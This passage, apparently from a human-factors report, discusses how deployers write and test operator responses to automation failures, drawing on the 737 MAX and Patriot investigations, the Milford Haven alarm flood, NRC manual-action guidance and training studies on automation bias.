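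The three crews responded differently from one another, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB attributed part of this to the number of simultaneous alerts, which raise workload and make it harder to see which procedure should come first. It compared the flights with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when blocked speed sensors produced a series of messages that the crew could not connect with the right procedure. FAA researchers had written about the same difficulty in 1996. In 2002, a joint FAA-industry study reported that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

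In September 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reconsider every 737 MAX assessment that assumed pilots would act immediately and correctly, considering all the alerts that might sound at once, and to change the design, procedures or training where needed. It wanted manufacturers of other large aircraft to do the same, and the FAA to alert foreign regulators. It also asked the FAA to develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and then write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations were to set design standards for systems that show pilots which action matters most when several alerts appear, and then to require that such systems be installed.

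These proposals put most of the work on the people who design and certify aircraft. The NTSB stressed at the time that it was not analysing the pilots' actions, which it left to the accident investigations.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau published its final report, *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ*, in December 2022. The report's single probable cause, reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading, and its "unrecoverable activation system". The report also listed ten contributing factors, and Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302* notes that all ten concern MCAS and Boeing.

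The BEA agreed with Ethiopia about MCAS's role but objected that its report left out the crew's performance, especially before MCAS first activated. The BEA wanted the report to state that the pilots had not carried out the stall recovery procedure or the Airspeed Unreliable checklist, that the captain had insisted on the autopilot when the stall procedure called for disengaging it, and that he had used too little electric trim and never reduced thrust. It also wanted the airline's reliance on Logipad listed as a factor. The first officer had 300 hours of total flying experience, and the BEA thought events had overwhelmed him from the moment the stick shaker started. It regretted that Ethiopia had removed the passages showing his difficulties from the published cockpit transcript.

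The NTSB also objected. Aviation Week reports that both agencies accused Ethiopia of ignoring or suppressing information from the flight recorders, and that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had mattered even more than the design. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports that the two agencies also said the evidence pointed to a bird having struck the sensor. In the same article, Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB accident investigator, fully accepts Boeing's responsibility but calls the Ethiopian report "deeply flawed". Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died on the flight, feared that the argument would make people doubt the main cause of both crashes.

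The BEA has a strong point about the early part of the flight. The first steps of the Airspeed Unreliable checklist are to turn off the autopilot and automatic throttle and set a fixed nose angle and lower thrust. A crew that had done this would probably have been flying more slowly when MCAS activated, and might have been able to turn the trim wheel. "Unrecoverable" is also too strong for MCAS failures in general, because the first Lion Air crew recovered.

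The BEA's list of missed actions is weaker evidence than it appears that the crew were unusually poor. The earlier Lion Air pilots also needed several activations to work out what was happening. The BEA cites against the captain later sessions in Boeing's simulator, in which crews found it instinctive to trim until the column was light. But those sessions took place after both crashes, so the crews presumably had a fair idea of what was coming, which the captain did not have. A deployer also has to write procedures for the crews it has, which in this case included a first officer with 300 hours.

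In November 2020 the FAA replaced its directive with one that required new flight control software, new display software, wiring changes and a test of the sensors, as well as revised procedures (FAA, 2020).

### A second look that became an order to fire

Patriot units in Iraq had no written procedure for responding when the system falsely labeled a target as a missile, so they improvised one after the loss of the Tornado. Hawley writes that units put their launchers on standby. The system could still track and classify targets in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each engagement.

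On 2 April, when the false track in Hawley's account appeared, the tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only standby was keeping them from firing. The first launcher to become available fired, and the interceptor destroyed the F/A-18. Central Command said that the headquarters had ordered a launch, and in effect it had. Hawley says that the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

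Everyone involved knew that Patriot could shoot down a friendly aircraft, so another warning would have added little. The workaround gave crews a pause, but Hawley describes no check for them to make during it, such as asking whether another radar could see the missile. "Ready" normally means that a launcher can fire when someone decides to, but under the workaround, ordering a launcher to "ready" was the decision to fire. A rehearsal with one false track might well have exposed the problem.

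Semi-automatic mode would have made the decision explicit, but Hawley thinks it is too slow for ballistic missiles. A smaller change would have been to keep the standby arrangement and have the tactical director confirm the target before anyone touched a launcher.

After the second loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get permission, so the rule protected friendly aircraft by effectively removing Patriot from combat. No more ballistic missiles came, so the units never had to engage one under the new rule.

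### Finding the step that failed

The action available to the Ethiopian pilots no longer worked by the time they took it, and the Patriot units had a pause but no check to make during it. A deployer can often find the step that failed by watching crews in a simulator or reviewing recordings of incidents and near misses.

| Broken step | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling the notice | Operators have signed for it but cannot describe the fault a month later | Ask them to explain it in their own words, and put a short reminder at the console |
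| Noticing the cue | The cue was on the display, and nobody looked at it or mentioned it | Make it more prominent, suppress alerts that compete with it, or choose another cue |
| Recognising the fault | Crews facing the same alerts start different checklists, or none | State which procedure comes first, and have the display identify the common cause |
| Choosing an action | Operators name the fault correctly, then hesitate or improvise | Give one default action, with the order of its steps and the point at which each is complete |
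| Having authority | Operators ask permission and wait for an answer | Delegate the decision in advance, or restrict what the system may do until permission arrives |
| Acting in time | Operators take the right action after the harm is done | Move the cue earlier, shorten the action, or add a guard that does not depend on the operator |
| Getting the result | Operators follow the procedure and the fault continues, or the procedure causes a new one | Change the procedure or the equipment, and try it at the speeds, forces and settings that the fault produces |

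## Writing a response and testing that it can be carried out

The record for the hypothetical air defence classifier still has a blank response field. To fill it, the chief of operations has to write instructions that a crew can carry out before the harm occurs, then test whether real crews do so in time. Boeing mostly skipped this test with the 737 MAX when it assumed that pilots would react at once.

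### The parts of a response

A response plan has seven parts, in roughly the order in which the crew will need them:

1. the cue that starts it
2. a quick check against an independent source
3. the action
4. the person authorised to take it
5. the time allowed
6. the fallback if the action fails or the check gives no answer
7. the return to normal use

The cue for the classifier is a "missile" label on a track that had been flying level at an aircraft's speed.

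A check is independent if the fault that caused the wrong label could not also make the check wrong. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide to judging whether nuclear plant staff can keep a reactor safe by hand during a fire, gives an example of a check that is not independent. If a fire corrupts a reactor's pressure signal, it also corrupts any other reading calculated from that signal. The two wrong readings then match and may look normal. A second battery running the same classifier would be a poor check for the same reason. The controller at the nearby airfield is a better check because the controller is talking to the pilots.

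The plan should state what each answer to the check means, including no answer, which in the case of IFF means very little.

The action has to include a default, either stopping the system or letting it continue. A chemical plant usually has a safe stopped state, though a sudden shutdown has its own hazards. An aircraft in flight has no such state. The better default is usually the one the crew can undo, because it gives them time to find out more.

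Having two people make the decision takes longer, and it is worth the time only if the second person looks at different evidence. A procedure can require two people to agree to launch but let one person decide to hold fire. Whoever is assigned the response must also be free to carry it out. The NRC does not want a plant to rely on an operator for a manual action during a fire if that operator would be fighting the fire.

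If crews have only seconds to respond, they should know the first few steps by heart and can read the rest from a checklist. The NRC advises that operators generally should not depend on having time to find and read a procedure they seldom use.

The time allowed for the response starts when the cue appears, even if the operator notices it later. Returning to normal use needs its own instructions because it can be dangerous. For example, an order to bring Patriot launchers out of standby caused a launch.

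### Alarms that call for a response

The process industries have applied a similar discipline to alarms for decades. The main documents are the American standard ISA-18.2, the international standard IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users. All three start from the rule that an alarm must require a timely response from the operator. If the operator doesn't need to act, the message belongs in a log or on a status display.

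To apply the rule, a team reviews a plant's alarms one at a time, a process that ISA-18.2 calls *rationalisation*. For each alarm, the team records the likely cause, the consequence of doing nothing, the action the operator should take, and the time available for it. The severity of the consequence and the time available determine the alarm's priority. If the team can't name an action, it removes the alarm. If the action takes longer than the time available, the alarm has to sound earlier or a machine has to take the action.

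The explosion at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven, in Wales, shows what operators face when alarms have no such limits. On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the refinery. In the unit that cracks heavy oil into lighter products, a valve on the outlet of one column was shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up, escaped through the relief system and overfilled the *knock-out drum*, a vessel meant to catch liquid before gas reaches the flare. A pipe leading from the drum broke about five hours after the trouble began. The escaping hydrocarbons exploded and injured 26 people.

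The full investigation report (1997) by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, found that the two operators had received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. If each alarm had taken one operator only ten seconds, the two of them would have needed 23 minutes to deal with them all. Under EEMUA 191, published five years after the explosion, fewer than ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset is manageable and more than 100 is excessive.

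The flood of alarms was one of several causes. HSE's short summary, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, says that the number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also lists the false valve indication, screens that gave no overview of the process, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. With fewer alarms, the operators would have had a better chance of noticing that the drum was filling, although the valve indication would still have been false.

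The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws several lessons in its *Milford Haven incident summary*. Plants should document the operator's response to each alarm and have no more alarms than the operator can effectively monitor. Knock-out drums should have a critical high-level alarm that promptly starts the removal of liquid, fast enough to keep the drum from overfilling. An alarm review would record this last lesson as follows (the times are invented):

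| Field | Entry for a high level in the knock-out drum |
|---|---|
| Cause | Liquid is entering the relief system faster than the pumps remove it |
| Consequence | Liquid reaches the flare line, which may break |
| Action | Start the high-capacity pump. If the level is still rising after 2 minutes, shut down the unit that is feeding the drum |
| Time | 10 minutes from the alarm to an overfull drum |

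To fill in the action field, the team has to ask whether the plant has a pump that can empty the drum fast enough. If it has none, the operator can only shut the unit down, and the team should write that in the entry.

Alarm reviews deal with conditions that already trigger an alarm, as when a level sensor sets off the drum alarm, but a classifier's errors might not trigger any alert. If software can recognise the cue that the classifier is wrong, the developer can turn that cue into an alarm. Otherwise the operator has to spot it.

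### Time available and time required

The NRC normally requires older reactors to have physical protection for their shutdown equipment if one fire could disable both the main set and its backup. A plant can use a barrier that withstands fire for three hours, or it can combine fire detectors and automatic suppression with either a one-hour barrier or 20 feet of clear space. Some plants asked for exemptions so that they could rely on sending staff to open valves or pull circuit breakers by hand. The NRC wrote its guide for the officials who judge those requests.

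The guide distinguishes *feasible* actions from *reliable* ones. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, and reliable if different crews can do so repeatedly under somewhat varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

The time available runs from the cue to the harm. The time required covers diagnosing the problem, deciding what to do, fetching tools, travelling, taking the action and confirming that it worked. The test is

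$$\text{time required} + \text{margin} \le \text{time available}$$

The plant runs a demonstration to measure how long the action takes. It picks an established crew at random and may not choose only from crews who have just had the training. The crew works with the minimum staff and collects tools from where they are normally kept. If the plant's valve wheels tend to be stiff, the plant has to assume stiff wheels in the demonstration. For actions that respond to a failure, the analysts assume that the equipment fails at the moment that leaves the crew the least time. If the crew can't finish in time, the plant has to change the action or go back to a measure such as a fire barrier.

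The time margin covers delays that the demonstration doesn't include. Smoke, locked doors and faulty radios can slow a crew down. Crews also differ in strength, memory, teamwork and how they react to time pressure, so timing one randomly chosen crew doesn't show how long a slower crew would need.

The NRC considered setting a standard margin. It searched for data and found none it could use, so in 2004 it convened six experts, five of them its own staff. In one exercise, they considered two operators who had to protect a cooling system by pulling breakers and closing a valve, which supposedly took 24 minutes in a demonstration. The experts estimated it would take 28 to 46 minutes in a real fire. They differed most over closing the valve by hand, which took four minutes in the demonstration. Their estimates for a real fire ranged from five to 14 minutes.

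In a harder version, the fire had already shut three other valves, and the demonstration time was 32 minutes. The experts' additions raised this to 43–60 minutes. The NRC describes that as an increase of roughly 50–100%, but the figures give about 35–86%. The panel chose a factor of at least two, partly to leave time for crews to recover from their own mistakes. A crew that took 15 minutes in the demonstration would need at least 30 minutes available.

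This factor of two is expert judgement, and the NRC dropped the rule that would have used it. The guide says that plants need not always show it. The guide's broader method has lasted better than the factor. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one American plant's review of its own manual actions against the guide, is 98 pages long and includes photographs of the equipment operators would have to handle. Choi, Kang and Jung (2024), of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, used the guide's definition of a manual action and interviewed plant operators about how long such actions take. Interviews are cheaper than demonstrations, but the NRC warns that operators can be optimistic about their own speed.

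### Forty seconds to hold fire

Suppose the invented air defence unit runs its system in automatic mode during missile attacks. The system launches an interceptor 40 seconds after a missile label appears on a track, unless someone orders it to hold fire on that track. Nobody can recall the interceptor after launch.

The chief of operations drafts a plan in which the operator notices the cue (8 seconds), calls the airfield controller on an open voice line to ask whether an aircraft is there (12 seconds), gets the tactical director's permission (20 seconds) and orders the hold (4 seconds). Each step is sensible, but together they take 44 seconds. The interceptor is already in the air by then, so a crew that followed the plan perfectly would still shoot down the aircraft.

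Getting permission takes the longest. If the tactical director has already delegated the power to hold fire, the operator can finish in 24 seconds, which leaves a margin of 16 seconds and makes the plan feasible. But the NRC's panel would have doubled the 24 seconds to 48, which is 8 seconds too long.

The operator can also hold fire before calling the airfield, because a hold is as easy to release as to impose. Acting before calling would be a bad idea if the action were irreversible.

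| Step | Permission first | Power to hold delegated | Delegated, with the hold before the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the cue | 8 s | 8 s | 8 s |
| Call the airfield | 12 s | 12 s | After the hold |
| Get permission | 20 s | Given in advance | Given in advance |
| Order the hold | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Time until fire is held | 44 s | 24 s | 12 s |
| The same, doubled | 88 s | 48 s | 24 s |

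Holding first causes little delay. If the call takes its usual 12 seconds and the controller knows of no aircraft there, the operator can release the hold about 24 seconds after the label appeared, and the launch still goes ahead at 40 seconds, as it would have without the hold. If the controller doesn't answer, the hold gives the operator time to ask the tactical director, who would decide after about 44 seconds.

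All these times are guesses until somebody measures them. The unit should insert a false missile label among ordinary tracks in a simulator, without telling the crew which label is false, and time each step. It should record how much the times vary as well as their average. If crews took 24 seconds on average and their times followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 seconds, about 2% of them would miss the 40-second limit. With a standard deviation of 12 seconds, 9% would. A few successful trials don't prove much, because even if ten crews out of ten finish in time, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from zero to about 31%.

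The NRC's factor of two also may not suit a task this short. By the guide's standards, a few tens of minutes is a short time, and even then its method may not work at all in some cases. A five-second delay from surprise hardly matters in a 24-minute job, but it takes up an eighth of a 40-second limit. The chief of operations should therefore rely more on the spread of the unit's own measured times than on the factor.

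### The cost of holding fire

The plan needs to limit how long a hold can last, because a hold longer than 40 seconds delays the launch. If the label was right, that delay gives the missile more time to reach its target.

Suppose an interceptor launched at 40 seconds destroys a missile 90% of the time, and one launched at 60 seconds does so 80% of the time. Any later launch is useless. A missile that gets through kills ten people on average. An interceptor fired at a friendly aircraft destroys it 90% of the time and kills its crew of two. The table gives the expected deaths for every 100 tracks labeled as missiles, if the interceptor crew can identify each track by 60 seconds.

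| Tracks | Launch at 40 s | Hold, then launch at 60 s on missiles only | Never launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 missiles, 50 aircraft | 140 | 100 | 500 |
| 91 missiles, 9 aircraft | 107 | 182 | 910 |

A hold of up to 60 seconds saves lives if fewer than about 64% of the tracks are missiles. In a heavy attack, 91% of the tracks labelled as missiles are missiles, so holding fire on all of them would lead to more deaths. The unit should therefore hold fire only on tracks with the cue, which are more likely than others to be aircraft. Ideally the developer would measure how much more likely, because if the cue is a weak sign, holding fire could still do more harm than good.

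The table also assumes that the crew identifies the track within 60 seconds. Otherwise, someone still has to decide whether to launch. If half the tracks are missiles, launching at 60 seconds leads to 190 expected deaths per 100 tracks, compared with 500 for never launching. On these figures, the hold should end at 60 seconds unless somebody has identified the track as an aircraft. Never launching would be better only if fewer than about 18% of such tracks were missiles.

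This default will eventually kill a friendly crew if the airfield often fails to answer. The commander should choose it knowingly and in writing, so that an operator doesn't have to make the choice with seconds left. The commander may also give more weight to a death caused by their own side than to one caused by the enemy, for example because pilots who fear their own air defences may refuse to fly near them. If so, the commander can change the figures and recalculate the break-even point.

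### The completed record

The chief of operations can now fill in the blank fields. The entry for the consequence also needs to be broader, because in automatic mode the system can launch without anyone's approval.

| Field | Entry for the track classifier |
|---|---|
| Frequency | About 40 of every 500 friendly aircraft descend steeply. In trials the classifier mislabelled 4 of 40 such aircraft (95% interval about 3% to 24%) |
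| Consequence | The system launches, or the operator authorises a launch, and kills a friendly crew |
| Response: cue | A "missile" label on a track that was flying level at an aircraft's speed |
| Response: action and authority | The duty operator holds fire on that track, from memory and without asking |
| Response: time allowed | 12 seconds from the label to the hold, and never more than 40 |
| Response: check | Ask the airfield controller whether an aircraft is there. If so, keep holding. If not, release the hold |
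| Response: fallback | If the controller doesn't answer, ask the tactical director. If nobody has identified an aircraft by 60 seconds, the hold ends. If the display doesn't confirm the hold, take the launcher offline |
| Response: return to normal | The tactical director closes the hold once the crew has identified the track. Before a launcher goes back online, the crew reads out its mode and any tracks it is about to engage |

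The plan puts the action before the check because the operator can undo the action. The plan is a draft until crews have carried it out in the time allowed. The notice to operators should wait for that test unless the unit is already using the system, in which case the chief of operations should warn the crews now and give them the draft plan, labeled as untested.

Some aircraft will still be at risk. The airfield controller may not know about a damaged aircraft that is heading for the nearest runway. The plan also does not protect an aircraft that is already descending when the radar first detects it.

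### When the system has to change

If the operator has no cue or too little time, the deployer has to change the system or restrict its use.

The Army eventually did this with Patriot. Hawley's article in Armed Forces Journal describes a modification called *Weapon Safe*, which replaced the practice of keeping launchers on standby. Under Weapon Safe, Patriot does not engage a track until an operator explicitly consents. Hawley says the modification had the same operational effect as standby without the drawback, and calls it a step back from fully automated engagement.

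The modification reverses what happens when a crew is slow. Under Weapon Safe, nothing launches unless the crew consents, so an unrecognised false label is much less likely to kill a friendly pilot. But a real missile gets through if the crew takes too long to consent. For the invented unit, Weapon Safe would remove the 40-second deadline for holding fire and leave the 60-second deadline for launching.

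A consent button doesn't give the operator any new information. If the system has mislabeled a friendly aircraft, an operator who trusts the label can consent without examining the evidence, and the interceptor will launch just as it would have in automatic mode. Hawley's article gives no figures on how often crews using the feature refuse consent, or how long they take to give it. It reports that his team was mildly surprised by how much new training the design changes required, which was needed because crews then used the system differently and had to have new procedures.

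### Written playbooks in software operations

Companies that run large online services also write responses in advance. When monitoring software detects a fault, it pages an engineer, who may open a *playbook*, a document that explains the alert and lists steps for diagnosing and fixing the problem. In the introduction to Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who founded the team that keeps Google's services running, claims that recording best practice in a playbook improves the mean time to repair roughly threefold compared with "winging it".

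This is weak evidence for the size of the effect. Sloss gives no data or incident count and doesn't describe how Google made the comparison. Engineers are also more likely to write playbooks for faults they have seen before and understand, which they would probably fix faster even without one. The claim is useful as the judgement of someone with long experience of outages at one company. A company could test it without spending much by writing playbooks for a random half of its alerts and comparing repair times with the other half.

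The result might not carry over to air defence anyway. An engineer with a broken service often has minutes or hours, can read while working, and can usually undo a bad change. The air defence operator has 12 seconds and has to act from memory.

Other advice in Google's book applies better here. It recommends paging an engineer only when the response requires intelligence. A computer can usually carry out a mechanical response. In the invented unit's first step, which is nearly mechanical, the operator compares the label with the track's earlier speed and height and then holds fire. Software could make that comparison in well under a second, hold fire on the track and alert the operator, who would then have the full 40 seconds to call the airfield and decide whether to release the hold.

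## Putting failure points into training

Under the plan for the invented classifier, the duty operator must spot a cue and hold fire within 12 seconds, from memory. Few people could do that after only reading about it, so the unit has to train its crews. It can describe the classifier's failures to them, let them experience those failures in a simulator, or teach them a general duty to keep watching the system. Most of the experimental evidence on these methods comes from students, online volunteers and car drivers.

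### Hearing about a failure and meeting one

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulated spacecraft to compare telling people about automation failures with letting them experience failures. The life-support system ran automatically until a fault occurred. An automated aid then raised the alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. Checking took time away from two small side tasks.

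Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, exposed some of their 24 participants to rare failures of the aid during training. Those participants later checked its advice significantly more thoroughly than the others, though the researchers thought such training might not completely prevent inadequate checking. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of participants in that experiment followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis.

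In a companion experiment on missed alarms, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey recruited 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23. The students spent four hours learning to find and manage faults by hand. On the second day, the researchers told all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in the practice runs, and the experimenter then reviewed each of these students' fault records to make sure they had noticed the misses. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

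Eight of the 10 students (80%) who had only been told about failures overlooked that fault, compared with 2 of the 11 (18%) who had encountered missed alarms in practice. The groups were tiny, but the difference is too large to attribute easily to chance.

When the aid missed another fault a little later, the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% overlooking it. The students who had only heard about failures had now experienced one, and they learned about as much from it as the others had learned in practice. In air defence, the first failure a crew experiences might kill somebody, and the main reason for simulator training is that the crew can have its first failure there instead.

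The benefit of the training was also limited to the kind of failure practised. When the last fault of the session came with a wrong diagnosis, about 74% of the students followed it, whether or not they had practised with missed alarms. Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had reported in 2006 that practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them monitor more closely when no alarm was showing. Bahner and colleagues regard this specificity as partly desirable, because someone who has seen one function fail has no reason to distrust all the others. But it also means that crews need to practise each failure separately, since a crew drilled on friendly aircraft labelled as missiles may be no better prepared for a false track with no object behind it, or for a missile labelled as an aircraft.

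Manzey and colleagues tested how long the effect of one failure lasts. All 88 of their students had passed a test of finding faults by hand. *Misuse of automation*, the group's conference paper on the same experiment (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey), adds that the researchers had told every student that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check its diagnoses. Half of the students then got a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, and all of them got one at the end. Nine of the 44 students without the early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had experienced it.

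In the longer sessions, students who met the early failure lost much of their trust in the aid and regained it only slowly. Even after their trust had partly recovered, they went on checking 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the other students. This suggests that one well-placed failure can change people's checking habits as well as their trust. But even the longest sessions included only about two hours of work, so the experiment can't show whether the habit would last through six quiet months on an air defence crew.

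### Looking without seeing

Eleven of those 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Six had skipped some of the readings that would have exposed it, and the other five had looked at all of them. When the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of those five could not report them correctly. Three reported a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, although the flow on their screens had been much too low.

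Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 11 of the 18 people who followed wrong advice had checked everything necessary.

This is a problem for any plan with a step such as "check the track history", because a crew can carry out the step without taking in what they see. Trainers can ask operators to say what they found, for example "level, aircraft speed, then the missile label". They can also occasionally freeze the simulator and ask, as the Berlin researchers did. The researchers used the question to measure attention and did not test whether it improves attention, but trying it takes little effort.

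*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that Manzey co-wrote, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" and that it affects experts and teams as well as novices. The later experiment doesn't really contradict this, because the fall from 20% to 5% is a large benefit but still leaves 5% for a deployer to plan for, preferably with a guard that works when the crew is wrong.

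### Lessons that give an example and then the rule

Trainers can combine experience with description. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built short lessons about when people should rely on an AI or ignore it. In each lesson, the trainee first tried an example with the AI's answer on screen and learned whether they and the AI had been right. The lesson then described the wider type of case, showed how well people and the AI usually did on it, and recommended whether to use the AI. Trainees repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

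The researchers tried this on two tasks with participants recruited online. In one, participants said whether a blurred road photograph contained a traffic light. In the other, participants answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older language model.

| Condition | Traffic lights: correct | Exam questions: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
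| Person with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, after lessons and with recommendations on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Person with AI, recommendations on screen but no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by about five percentage points, which was statistically significant. They did nothing for the exam questions.

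Everyone who used the AI, including those who had no lessons, first read a card describing it. For traffic lights, the card gave the AI's accuracy on several types of picture, such as 62% for pictures with one to four lights and 86% for pictures with none. The gain therefore measures what the lessons added to a written description. A deployer that has already issued a notice faces a similar choice about whether to add lessons.

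The difference between the tasks probably comes from how well people could do without the AI. On traffic lights, people and the AI were about equally good, so someone who knew when to trust their own judgment over the AI's could do better than either alone. On the exam questions, people alone got barely half right. Learning that the AI is weak in a subject doesn't give them the answer, and the notices about hotel reviews had the same problem.

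Trainers should probably state the rule after the example instead of leaving trainees to find it. In a previous study by members of the same team, people had to work out the AI's weak areas from examples. Only half described those areas accurately, and that half performed significantly better than the rest. In the 2023 study, one group had simpler lessons with examples and feedback but no stated rule. That group reached 80.4% on traffic lights, which was not significantly better than having no lessons. Those lessons also covered different types of case, so the missing rule may not be the reason.

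Recommendations on the screen were a poor substitute for lessons. With them, performance on the exam questions was about five points lower, and people took six seconds longer per question. The researchers call the drop weakly significant, but after their correction for multiple tests it could plausibly be due to chance.

### Teaching the duty to monitor

Describing failures takes little effort, but the list can grow too long to remember. DeGuzman (2023), in *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto, raises this problem for cars that steer and keep their distance automatically while the driver supervises. Among surveyed drivers who had used these systems, knowing more about the systems' limitations made no significant difference to trust or intended reliance.

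DeGuzman therefore made two kinds of training video, one teaching the system's limitations and the other stressing that the driver remains responsible for the car. An online comparison found few differences between them, but the significant ones suggested that teaching limitations may have drawbacks. Interviews also suggested that the limitations video could put off people who had never used such a system.

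The clearer result came from a driving simulator in which the car reminded drivers to watch the road. Drivers who had seen the responsibility video took fewer long glances at a distracting task and took control sooner when a conflict developed. The limitations video did not have these benefits. *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), by DeGuzman and Birsen Donmez, reports the same pattern in comparison with a group that had no training. It also reports added benefits in the events that the training had covered, so specific content seems to have helped even here.

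A duty to monitor covers failures that nobody has discovered yet, which lists and drills cannot. It also suits driving, where the right response to most surprises is to look at the road and take over. An air defence operator has no such general response. Even an operator who takes full responsibility for the screen still sees a missile symbol, and needs to know that the track's earlier speed matters and that they may hold fire without asking permission.

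A deployer can also stress the operator's responsibility instead of fixing the system, and then blame the operator for the next failure.

The unit should tell crews that the decision is theirs, describe the few failures that matter, and spend most of its training time letting crews experience those failures.

### What Patriot crews practised

Patriot crews had mostly practised routines, which the Army's investigators called "rote drills". Hawley and Mares (2007) explain in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* that air defenders trained for the air battle much as they trained to move and set up their equipment, by repeating a fixed sequence until they could do it reliably. Repetition works for tasks like connecting a generator, but an air battle requires judgement about what a track really is, and far more situations can arise than any routine covers.

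The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard". The standard was a certificate called Table VIII. One Patriot battalion's programme had twelve such tables, with the first four covering basic skills, the next four intermediate and the last four advanced. Table VIII was the entry level for crews, and people the Army Research Laboratory interviewed often called it a learner's permit. A crew that held it could manage situations in which things were what they appeared to be, which was not true of the Tornado.

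Hawley and Mares also complain that the armed forces often fit training into whatever time is available, when they should continue until people are competent. They cite the psychologist Donald Norman's estimate that a novice at any complex activity needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert. This is a rule of thumb that does not come from data on Patriot crews. But if it is roughly right, a short course could not produce an expert, and a soldier who moved to another job within two years would leave before becoming one.

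Experience matters so much because experts rely on it to decide under pressure. Hawley and Mares draw on research by Gary Klein, who found that experts recognise a pattern they have met before, recall what they did about it, and quickly imagine whether the same action would work now. They rarely list options and compare them. A crew that has practised only on textbook missiles has only that pattern to recognise, and a misclassified aircraft fits it well enough for the crew to mistake it for a missile.

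After the shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and Mares agreed, but warned that adding the odd events of 2003 to a scenario would not be enough, because the next surprise would be different. They wanted crews to understand that the system is usually right but sometimes wrong, and to avoid both trusting it blindly and mistrusting it entirely, though they admitted that this is hard to teach.

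The Army seems to have been slow to make the change. From autumn 2005 to summer 2006, a unit trained for a test of new Patriot software that was meant to fix many of the problems from the war. The laboratory's team saw the unit complete its training events without meeting the performance objectives for individuals and crews. The team also saw many of the same faults it had described in an earlier report on training. This was a single unit, and the observers were judging it against their own advice. Still, three years after the shootdowns, one might have expected a test unit to do better than most.

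The US Navy had faced the same question earlier, after the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which carried the Aegis air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The Navy spent more than ten years researching how crews make decisions. According to Hawley and Mares, it concluded that good decisions depend above all on how well operators understand the situation, which depends on deep technical and tactical knowledge, and that a better display cannot make up for a marginally skilled operator. The Navy also decided that Aegis training had to go beyond routine drills to cover ambiguous situations, and that crews had to train as teams.

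The Army and Navy reached similar conclusions, but the Navy began its research about fifteen years before the Patriot shootdowns. Hawley and Mares treat the Navy as a model but give no figures showing that its crews made fewer mistakes afterwards. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the content of the training they recommend than for its effectiveness.

### A programme for the track classifier

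For the invented unit, training starts with a briefing on the notice and the response plan. The trainer shows recordings of steep descents, some labeled correctly and some incorrectly, and explains why the plan puts the hold before the call to the airfield. The trainer also has to tell operators how often the classifier is right, as well as how it fails.

Operators then practise alone on clear cases. In one, a track flies level at an aircraft's speed, begins to descend, and the system labels it a missile. In another, a real missile appears and the right response is to leave the system alone. As in Mozannar's lessons, the operator acts first, learns whether the label was right, and then reviews the rule. This stage lasts until the operator can reliably hold fire within 12 seconds when the cue appears.

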